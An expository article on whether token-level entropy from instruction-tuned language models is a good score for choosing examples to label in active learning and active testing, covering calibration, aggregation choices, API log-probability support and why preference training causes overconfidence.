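# Token-level entropy as a guide to which examples to label: overconfident language models, narrow scores and rewording

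## Choosing what to label by a model's uncertainty

Active learning and active testing are families of machine learning methods for choosing which examples to label from a large unlabelled pool when there is only enough money to label a few. A label is the correct answer to an example, usually provided by a person. Both kinds of method give each example an acquisition score, which determines whether, or with what probability, it is labelled. The hope is that labelling 100 well-chosen examples will be as useful as labelling several hundred random ones.

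Labeling can be slow and expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reported that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times the length of the recording, and that marking genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires a biologist with a PhD. Language models have made the problem more common, because people now use them for work that ordinary annotators cannot grade. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that grading niche tasks with no established benchmark often requires expensive specialists.

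Suppose a hospital has collected 10,000 questions about drug interactions and can pay a pharmacist to answer 100 of them. A language model can answer all 10,000 for very little money. The hospital can check the model's answers only on the 100 questions the pharmacist labels, so it has to decide which 100 to send.

### The model's probabilities as a score

One way to choose which examples to label is by the model's uncertainty, which takes little computation to measure. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. The entropy of this distribution measures how widely the probability is spread. It is zero if a single token has all the probability, and higher the more evenly many tokens share it.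 Entropy is usually measured in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69 nats.

Token-level entropy is appealing mainly because it can be computed without any labels. The hospital could have the model answer every question, record the entropy of each answer, and send the pharmacist the high-entropy questions to label.

Whether that works depends partly on the kind of model. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text. They then turn it into an instruction-tuned model, which acts as an assistant, by training it further on example answers, human preferences or rewards. Input to an instruction-tuned model is usually put into a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Base models tend to give fairly trustworthy probabilities. Instruction-tuned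 models are more accurate, but their probabilities are less trustworthy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) confirmed this on six pairs of models. The hospital would almost certainly use an instruction-tuned model.

### Choosing labels to train a model

In active learning, the hospital will train its model on the 100 questions it labels, so it wants the 100 that improve the model most. *From Selection to Generation*, a survey of the field by Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), describes the standard procedure as a loop of scoring the pool, labelling the chosen examples, training on them, and scoring again with the updated model until the budget runs out.

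Uncertainty was used for the scoring step before language models existed. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, wanted to sort news headlines into rare categories. If one headline in a thousand belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will often contain no members, which leaves a classifier little to learn from. So they trained a small classifier on three known members and used it to pick the four headlines whose probability of membership was closest to one half. They labeled these, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process 249 times. In the best case, this "uncertainty sampling" needed 1/500 as many labels as random choice for the same quality. Most gains are smaller. In an example from Settles, a classifier that told baseball posts from hockey posts reached an accuracy of 0.810 after 30 labels chosen by uncertainty, compared with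 0.730 after 30 random ones.

These classifiers started with almost no training, so their uncertainty was mostly about the task. A language model has already had a great deal of training, so the old results may not carry over. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) studied a problem close to the hospital's, choosing 100 sentences to label from a pool of 10,000 for translation. They tried three models on three language pairs. Picking the sentences with the highest average token entropy did not significantly beat random choice in any of the nine combinations, though with three runs for each, they could have missed a small advantage.

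### Choosing labels to test a model

In active testing the model does not change. The hospital has already chosen a model, called the target model, and wants to know how often it is wrong. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem as estimating a fixed model's average error over the whole pool from a handful of labels.

The baseline is uniform sampling, where every question has the same chance of going to the pharmacist. Suppose the target is wrong on 3,500 of the 10,000 questions, though nobody at the hospital knows this. A random 100 will contain 35 errors on average, so the estimate is right on average. But its standard error is about 4.8 percentage points, so one hospital in twenty would get an estimate below roughly 26% or above roughly 44%. An acquisition score is useful here only if it reduces that standard error with the same 100 labels.

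Kossen and colleagues derived that each question's score should be its expected loss, where loss is whatever measure of error the tester has picked. Computing this exactly would require the labels, so they use the predictions of a surrogate model in place of the missing answers. The target model could act as its own surrogate, but the two could then never disagree, and a question that the target gets wrong with great confidence would get a low score. A separate surrogate can also need much less computation than the target. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose test examples for the 70-billion-parameter version.

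They also found that they could choose examples without using the target at all, which is how entropy enters active testing. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target gave to the correct answer. If the surrogate's probabilities replace both the pharmacist's answer and the target's predictions, the expected loss is the surrogate's own entropy. This justifies using entropy as a score for testing, but only to the extent that the surrogate's probabilities are good.

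### Why the two tasks want different scores

It would be convenient if one score served both purposes. There are good reasons to doubt it.

Some of the hospital's questions are vague. One asks whether a drug is safe with grapefruit juice but leaves out the dose, so two pharmacists would answer it differently. Paying to label that question for training is nearly a waste, because the label won't resolve the disagreement. Popular active learning scores are therefore designed to ignore this kind of uncertainty and favor the kind that more data would remove. Vague questions do matter for testing, because the target will get a good share of them wrong, and those errors are part of the average that the hospital wants to know. Kossen and colleagues checked this on an image classifier and found that plain entropy gave better error estimates than mutual information, a standard active learning score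 that measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the model itself.

Testing and training also differ in how useful hard examples are. A tester needs to find out about the questions the target model fails on, but training on those questions may help little. When Flores and colleagues sorted their sentences by how well the model already translated them and trained on each tenth separately, the best results came from sentences the model already handled well or fairly well. An uncertainty score would select roughly the opposite. This result comes from one task with small training sets, so it doesn't show that hard examples are never worth labeling, but it weakens the assumption that the most uncertain examples are the most useful to learn from.

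Any selection by score also biases the sample, so that it no longer resembles the pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that this bias can help somewhat when the labels are used to train a neural network, because it partly offsets the network's tendency to overfit. The bias did harm with simpler models such as linear regression. When the labels are used to estimate a model's error, the bias has no such benefit and makes the estimate wrong.

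### Taking the top k or sampling by score

Once every question has a score, the hospital can use the scores in two ways.

Top-k selection takes the k highest-scoring examples, here the 100 questions with the highest entropy. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all, or compressing them into a narrow range without reordering them, doesn't change which questions are selected.

Proportional sampling draws examples at random, with each example's chance of selection equal to its score divided by the sum of all the scores in the pool. A question with an entropy of 0.4 nats is twice as likely to be drawn as one with 0.2. The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, so if all the scores are nearly equal, proportional sampling is nearly uniform, however well the scores rank the questions.

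Plain top-k is a bad idea for testing. The least certain questions tend to be harder than average, so their error rate overstates the pool's. If the hospital samples questions instead, it can correct for this because it knows the probability of drawing each one. A question five times as likely as average to be drawn gets about a fifth of the usual weight in the final average. Farquhar and colleagues worked out weights of this kind that make the estimate right on average, provided every question in the pool has some chance of selection. Top-k gives most of the pool no chance, but the researchers suggest easy fixes, such as picking uniformly at random some fraction of the time and using top-k otherwise.

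For training, the problem with top-k is redundancy. If the pool contains forty versions of the same warfarin question, a top-k batch can include all forty, even though the rest are worth much less after the pharmacist has answered one or two. In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) found that when labels arrive in batches, sampling at random with higher-scoring examples more likely to be picked did better than top-k and took almost no extra computation. They saw no remaining reason to use top-k for batches.

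### Calibration and ranking ability

Both rules use the model's uncertainty as a sign of where it is wrong. This sign can fail in two separate ways, which people often treat as one.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Ranking ability is how well an uncertainty score puts wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same AUROC, since AUROC depends only on order.

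In the hospital example, suppose the target gives half its answers a probability of 99%, and 80% of those are right. It gives the other half 95%, and only 50% of those are right. Average confidence is 97% and accuracy is 65%, so the model is badly overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, is 0.32. The order is still correct, since the less confident half contains 2,500 errors and the more confident half 1,000. AUROC is a modest 0.66, mainly because having only two confidence levels leaves many ties.

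Top-k takes all 100 questions from the 95% group and finds about 50 errors, where random choice would have found 35. Top-k therefore helps the hospital find mistakes, even though the model's probabilities are badly wrong if taken literally. But if the hospital uses the same sample to estimate the error rate, it will report 50% when the true rate is 35%.

A score that ranks questions correctly is enough for top-k to find errors, but it does not guarantee that proportional sampling beats uniform sampling. Suppose the score is one minus the stated probability, which is 0.05 for the 95% group and 0.01 for the 99% group. Questions in the 95% group are then five times as likely to be sampled, although their true error rate is only two and a half times as high. With the correcting weights the estimate is right on average, but its standard error is about 5.7 points, against 4.8 for uniform sampling.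 The sample contains few questions from the 99% group, and each error among them counts three times, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include one or two of those errors.

Conversely, well-calibrated scores can be useless for choosing what to label. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. A hospital model with 65% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated if it assigned 65% confidence to every answer, but its scores would not distinguish one example from another.

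Real models are often like the hospital's. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found most of them clearly overconfident. For the ten most accurate models, the probability of the chosen answer still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured confidence on open trivia questions by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and using the probability of "Yes". On these questions, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had a very poor ECE of 0.411 but a quite usable AUROC of 0.775.

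The hospital can't look up these calibration figures for its own model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Even a published figure would only describe the probability of a short answer, whereas the hospital's model writes sentences. The obvious way to score a longer answer is to average the entropy over all its tokens. Liu and colleagues tried this for active testing, and it did not beat uniform sampling. They attribute this to overconfidence, which keeps the scores low and close together, and to rewording, which raises entropy when a model could phrase the same answer in several ways. But Berrada and colleagues had good results with entropy on one-word answers. When does token-level entropy pick better examples than chance, and why does it sometimes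 fail?

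## How a token-level entropy score is calculated

To score one of its 10,000 questions, the hospital puts the question into the model's chat template and has the model write an answer. The next-token distribution at each position depends on the question and the tokens already written. The hospital computes the entropy of this distribution at every position and combines the entropies into one number for the question.

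If the tokens in the vocabulary have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ at some position, the entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and at each position only two tokens have nonzero probability. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 at the first position, 0.99 and 0.01 at the second, and 0.5 and 0.5 at the third. The entropy at the first position is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats. The same calculation gives 0.056 nats for the second position and 0.693 nats for the third. The total is 1.074 nats, and dividing by three gives a token-averaged entropy of 0.358 nats.

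At the first position, the unlikely token adds more than twice as much to the entropy as the likely one. Entropy therefore depends heavily on the less likely tokens, which many settings and services leave out.

### What the sum measures

The sum has a clear meaning. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the negative logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. Averaged over all the answers the model could write, the negative logarithm is by definition the entropy of the whole answer, and each term in the sum becomes the expected entropy at its position. So

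$$H(\text{answer}) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(\text{answer})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t H_t\right]$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at position $t$ of a sampled answer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use this identity to treat the summed entropies of one sampled answer as an unbiased estimate of the whole answer's entropy.

Suppose a question asks when to take a tablet, and the model answers "Fasting" with probability 0.5, "With breakfast" with probability 0.25 and "With dinner" with probability 0.25. The entropy over these three answers is 1.040 nats. If the model writes "Fasting", the hospital sees one even split, between "Fasting" and "With", and the sum is 0.693. If it writes either of the other answers, the hospital also sees an even split between "breakfast" and "dinner", and the sum is 1.386. Each case occurs half the time, so the average sum is also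 1.040.

So a single answer gives a noisy estimate that is right on average, but only if the model samples the answer from the same probabilities used to calculate the entropy. This doesn't hold for greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, or after dividing by length. In the tablet example, dividing by length would give every answer a score of 0.693.

### One number from many positions

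The hospital could also use the entropy of the first token alone, the largest entropy in the answer, or the average over the 10% of positions with the highest entropy. The table compares these scores on the three-token example and on two made-up 40-token answers. In the first made-up answer, the model gives two doses equal probability at one position (0.693 nats) and is nearly certain everywhere else (0.01). In the second, it is slightly uncertain at every position (0.05).

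| Score (nats) | Three-token example | One doubtful dose | Slight doubt throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.325 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Sum | 1.074 | 1.083 | 2.000 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| Maximum | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| Average of top 10% | 0.693 | 0.181 | 0.050 |

A pharmacist would rather see the answer with the doubtful dose. The sum and the average both rank it below the other one.

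Scoring only the first token makes good sense when that token is the answer, such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The model then needs only one step of computation per question. Berrada and colleagues had good results with entropy on one-word answers, which are close to this case. If the answer starts "The recommended dose is", the first token carries almost no information about the dose.

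Summing the token entropies stays closest to the entropy of the whole answer, but the sum grows with length. An answer of 100 tokens with 0.05 nats at each has a higher sum than a five-token answer with 0.5 nats at each. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses a related score, the negative log-probability of a single answer, and averages it over tokens. The paper's reason is that harder programming problems need longer answers, so a sum would partly measure length. This is a slightly odd reason to give up the sum, since length would still help identify the hard problems. But in a pool of mixed tasks, a request for a list of side effects would outrank a hard yes-or-no question only because the list is long.

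The average removes most of this effect but dilutes the decisive tokens. In a 40-token answer, one decisive token counts for a fortieth of the score, the same as "the" or a comma. The maximum avoids dilution but depends on a single position, and a long answer has more chances to contain one high value. It will also rise when the model gives "drug" and "medicine" similar probabilities, even though either word would mean the same to the patient. The top 10% is a compromise between the maximum and the average.

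Another option is to leave out positions that don't matter. In *HEPUKE*, Shang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps particle physicists write analysis programs, and they averaged entropy over the code alone, without the free-text notes. They also used entropy to pick an earlier program as a model for each new one. Giving weight to the steps that select which particle collisions to analyse worked slightly better than giving it to the whole program, with results reaching 65.0% of the best achievable physics accuracy, against 63.8%. The gain is small, on 200 programs, but it is in the direction expected from dilution. The hospital could similarly score only the drug names, doses and words like "not", though someone would have to write a rule for finding them.

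### Entropy or the probability of what the model wrote

All of these scores use the full distribution at each position. A related score takes less computation because it uses only the probability of the token the model wrote. In the three-token example, if the model writes the likelier token at the first two positions, the negative log-probabilities are 0.105, 0.010 and 0.693, with an average of 0.270. If it writes the 10% token first and the other distributions stay the same, the average is 1.002. The average entropy is 0.358 in both cases.

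Averaged over many samples, the negative log-probability of the generated tokens matches the entropy, because entropy is its expected value. With greedy decoding it is generally lower, because the most likely token's negative log-probability can never exceed the entropy at its position.

Predictive entropy is the name most papers give to the sampled version for whole answers. The model writes $N$ answers to the same question, and the score is the average of their negative log-probabilities:

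$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{answer}_n)$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over a random sample of answers instead of all possible ones. The length-normalised form divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens before averaging.

Entropy estimates from small samples can be much too low. Suppose the model gives one answer to a question 95% of the time, and 50 rare answers 0.1% of the time each. The true entropy is 0.39 nats. With ten samples, there is a 60% chance that all ten are the common answer, and the estimate is then 0.05. The estimate is right on average because an occasional rare answer pushes it far too high, but it will be much too low for most questions like this one. Yang and colleagues saw the same tendency when they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer exam questions, and their estimate kept rising as they went from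 4 samples to 64. If the answers in the example were single tokens, the full distribution over next tokens would give 0.39 in one step.

Large samples cost a lot. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers per question, which for the hospital's pool would mean two million answers.

The choice between the two methods matters less for long answers. Yang and colleagues prove that an answer's average negative log-probability converges to its average entropy as the answer gets longer. In their test on the same model, the scatter fell rapidly over the first ten tokens. They therefore use full entropies for short answers and log-probabilities for long ones, where storing the whole distribution at every position takes too much memory.

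Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, compared five versions of the score on the same 1,024 answers in each of three settings, with small Qwen models working as search agents. The versions were token-averaged entropy, the summed and averaged negative log-probabilities of one answer, and predictive entropy with and without length normalisation. Within each setting, AUROC differed by about 0.04 at most. The best version was different in each setting: length-normalised predictive entropy (0.720), token-averaged entropy (0.798) and plain predictive entropy (0.694). Token-averaged entropy looks like a sensible default because it needed one run per question, while the predictive entropies needed ten. However, the comparison covers only how the scores order the answers, and proportional sampling also depends on how widely the scores spread.

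### Temperature and cut-off probabilities

The same model can produce very different entropies for the same answer, depending on its settings.

A model divides its raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. The three-token example has an average entropy of 0.253 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.358 at 1 and 0.520 at 2. The even split stays at 0.693 nats at every temperature, so temperature also changes the relative sizes of the entropies. As temperature approaches zero, so does the entropy wherever one token is more probable than all the others.

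The hospital may well want its model to answer at a low temperature, but it can still calculate the entropy from the distribution at temperature 1. If it relies on an outside service, it needs to know which distribution the service reports. It can check by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the probabilities at the first position.

Top-p sampling, another common setting, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, the first two positions in the example each keep one token and have zero entropy, so the average falls to 0.231. Yang and colleagues computed their entropies this way, with p at 0.9, to describe the distribution the model actually samples from. This seems a poor way to choose what to label, because a question whose answer tokens each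 have a probability of 90% gets the same score of zero as one whose answer tokens each have 99%.

Commercial services usually cut the distribution too, often returning only the 20 likeliest tokens at each position. Shang and colleagues handle this by adding a term for the missing probability $m$:

$$H_{\text{tail}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \ln p_i - m \ln m, \qquad m = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i$$

For example, suppose a service returns only the top two tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and ten other tokens share the remaining 0.2 equally. The true entropy is 1.411 nats. Ignoring the missing tokens gives 0.628, and rescaling the top two to sum to one gives 0.562. The correction gives 0.950.

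That estimate is better but still too low, because the formula treats all the missing tokens as a single token. The shortfall is $m$ times the entropy within the missing part, here 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.461. When the model is confident and the top 20 tokens hold 99.9% of the probability, the shortfall is at most about 0.012 nats, even if 100,000 other tokens share the rest. The shortfall is largest where the model is least certain.

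### Which services return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read the full probability distribution over next tokens. Commercial APIs, which let a customer's software query a provider's model, often don't return even the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

OpenAI's interface can return the log-probability of each token in an answer and a list of likely alternatives, as OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no log-probabilities. For older models, *GPT All-Model API*, documentation from the reseller EvoLink, lists support in GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 but not in GPT-5.5 or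 5.6. Even supported models may not always return log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that they came back empty when the answer had to follow a fixed data format.

Google's support is less clear. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request up to 20 alternatives per position on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. However, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. In another forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests had worked until that day but now produced an error. These are individual reports, and support can change overnight, so the hospital should send a test request before planning around any of these services. DeepSeek's models are another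 option, and Shang and colleagues got their top-20 lists from one of them.

If reasoning is turned off to get probabilities but the hospital's staff will use the model with reasoning on, the entropy comes from a model that answers differently from the one they will rely on. An open-weight surrogate has the same weakness, but it at least provides the whole distribution.

### Why people trusted the score

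Entropy was a standard score well before chat models. *Active Learning for Argument Mining* (Solmsdorf, Trautmann and Schütze, 2021) used it to choose sentences in which annotators would mark arguments for and against a topic. The paper also tested least confidence, which is one minus the largest probability, and margin, which is the gap between the two largest probabilities. When there are only two possible outcomes, all three scores rank examples in the same order. In the argument-mining task, each outcome was a separate label with its own meaning, so a spread-out distribution meant doubt about the label. With a language model, many tokens can begin the same answer, so the distribution over tokens can be spread out even when one answer is much more likely than the others.

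The main justification for using entropy with language models in these years was the hypothesis that repeated samples should agree when a model knows an answer and differ when it makes one up. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022. The hypothesis held up fairly well on trivia questions, where entropy was lower on average for the questions that their 52-billion-parameter model got right. On programming problems, entropy became worse at separating success from failure as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the entropy of the answers was "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows something.

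Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) dropped this caveat in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, which used predictive entropy, computed from summed log-probabilities, to choose which prompts to send for preference labels. They justified the choice by citing Kadavath and colleagues as having shown that predictive entropy is a "well calibrated measure of uncertainty in LLMs". But the 2022 paper found good calibration for other quantities, mainly the probabilities of lettered multiple-choice options and the model's own estimate that an answer was true. Entropy can't be calibrated, because it isn't a probability of being right. Kadavath and colleagues also found this good calibration almost entirely in base models, whereas the hospital's model is instruction-tuned.

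## How instruction tuning changes confidence and entropy

Instruction tuning affects the hospital's scores by raising the model's confidence above its accuracy and lowering the entropy of its answers. These effects usually occur together, but entropy can also fall because a model has settled on one phrasing, without becoming more overconfident about the facts.

### How far confidence drifts from accuracy

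To calculate ECE, researchers sort $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. In the earlier hospital example, every answer falls in the top bin, so the ECE of 0.32 is simply that bin's gap.

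Averaging within a bin can hide errors. Suppose a model gives one set of answers 92% confidence and gets them all right, and gives an equally large set 98% confidence and gets 90% of them right. If both sets fall in the same bin, its average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero even though the model is more confident in the less accurate set. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE depends on binning choices that papers rarely justify. Studies also differ in what they count as confidence, so ECEs are safest to compare within a single study.

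Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities each model assigned to the letters A to D. They ran every tuned model with and without its chat template.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Error rate, tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
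| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

Tuning made all six models more accurate and worse calibrated. The error rate in the last column is also the ECE of a model that is completely certain of every answer it chooses. The paper describes calculating ECE over all four options of each question, but its figures are too high for that and fit a calculation over the chosen answers. Both Gemma models are about as overconfident as their accuracy allows, while the Llama models' ECE is roughly half their error rate. The larger model in each family has a lower ECE, mostly because it makes fewer mistakes. Llama's ECE is 54% of its error rate at 8 billion parameters and 53% at 70 billion.

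Open questions, which are closer to the hospital's, show the same pattern. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after tuning, but accuracy also fell from 55.3% to 45.6%. That drop would have added about 0.10 to ECE even if confidence had stayed the same, so only about 0.15 of the increase reflects higher confidence.

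None of these are frontier models. GPT-4 may be the most recent leading model with published calibration results, and its technical report showed that training on human feedback had worsened its calibration.

### Tuning, the chat template and "own" answers

On MMLU, instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.131 across the six models, and the chat template added another 0.027. But the template improved calibration in three of the six tuned models when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead measured confidence by asking whether an answer was correct and reading the probability of "true".

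The template seems to matter more for open questions. Huang and colleagues counted the wrong answers that models gave with at least 95% confidence. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave 18, while the tuned version gave 637 with the template and 108 without it. Removing the template undid 85% of the increase for Llama 3 8B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 49% for Mistral 7B. These results don't support very well Huang and colleagues' claim that most of the increase comes from the changed weights. The hospital could get better probabilities by leaving the template out, but it would then be scoring a model that behaves differently from the one its staff use.

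Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that part of the problem is how models treat answers presented as their own. They gave each model a question with an answer already filled in and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The answer was either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or supplied by the user. Average confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 0.158 when they measured confidence as the probability of "true", by 0.181 when the model stated a percentage, and by 0.268 when it picked a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". All six models showed the effect with all three methods.

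The experimenters filled in all four options in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the extra confidence comes from where the answer appears in the conversation, not from the model's reasons for choosing it. When a model grades itself, moving the answer into the user's message is an easy way to improve calibration, and it lowered ECE by 0.098 on average even for the least affected method. It doesn't help with token-level entropy, because the hospital measures that while the model is writing its own message.

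### Why predicting text gives trustworthy probabilities

For written answers, confidence in particular tokens matters less than confidence in what the answer means. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured the latter by having a model answer each question 50 times at temperature 1 and grouping the answers by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. They ran over 650 evaluations on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

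Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated by this measure, whether they replied in a word or in a full sentence. Even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The result for base models is surprising, because their training involves only tokens. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. To see why this should produce calibration over meanings, suppose that on some set of questions a base model puts 70% on its favourite meaning, which is correct only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of every wording of that meaning by 6/7, and the probability of everything else by 4/3. This leaves the relative probabilities of different wordings of the same meaning alone, so only the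 part of the loss that depends on the choice of meaning changes:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) = 0.696 \quad\longrightarrow\quad -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) = 0.673$$

Overconfidence therefore raises the model's loss by 0.023 nats per question, so training should remove it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this type would lower its loss.

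The rest of their argument is less certain. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. They argue that this improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything, since the adjustment has to start with the first token. To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict that distribution for maths word problems. The models whose add-ons came close to the right distribution were also better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

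### Why training on preferences and rewards does not

Reinforcement learning has the model write answers and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Consider a question that the model can answer with A or B, where the evidence it has makes A correct 60% of the time. If it answers A with probability $p$ and earns 1 for a correct answer, its expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

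The reward is highest at $p = 1$, so the best policy is to answer A every time, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. By contrast, the pretraining loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$. Xie and colleagues make this argument about the standard reinforcement learning methods, which concentrate probability on an answer even when its advantage is small.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common alternative that trains on pairs of answers, of which people preferred one. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

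$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a constant. Only the ratio between the two answers matters. If people always prefer the same answer, the loss keeps falling however large the ratio becomes.

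Even divided opinion can produce extreme probabilities. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals 0.6, which requires a ratio of $1.5^{1/\beta}$, or about 58 at the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$. Two answers that began equally likely would end up with relative probabilities of 98% and 2%. Training usually stops well short of this point but pushes toward it. Huang and colleagues tested the explanation by capping how far DPO could widen the gap in Mistral 7B, which cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

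The rewards can also favour confidence directly. Developers often use a reward model, trained on human preferences, to rate answers during reinforcement learning. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score to the end of answers and gave them to reward models. When two answers differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with a score of 7 to 10 than to the one with a score of 0 to 3, even for answers that were the worse ones in the original dataset.

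Models trained with such rewards or with DPO also stated higher confidence than they did before that training. When Leng and colleagues corrected the bias in a reward model for Llama 3 8B, the resulting model's ECE on maths word problems was 6.44 percentage points lower than with standard training. These results concern the confidence a model states in words. A similar preference for "is" over "may be" would lower token-level entropy too, but Leng and colleagues didn't measure that.

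Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks also give developers who train for high scores a reason to prefer models that guess, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning can make models underconfident. In the evaluations by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models were underconfident when they worked through maths problems step by step, but well calibrated when they had to answer the same problems immediately. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

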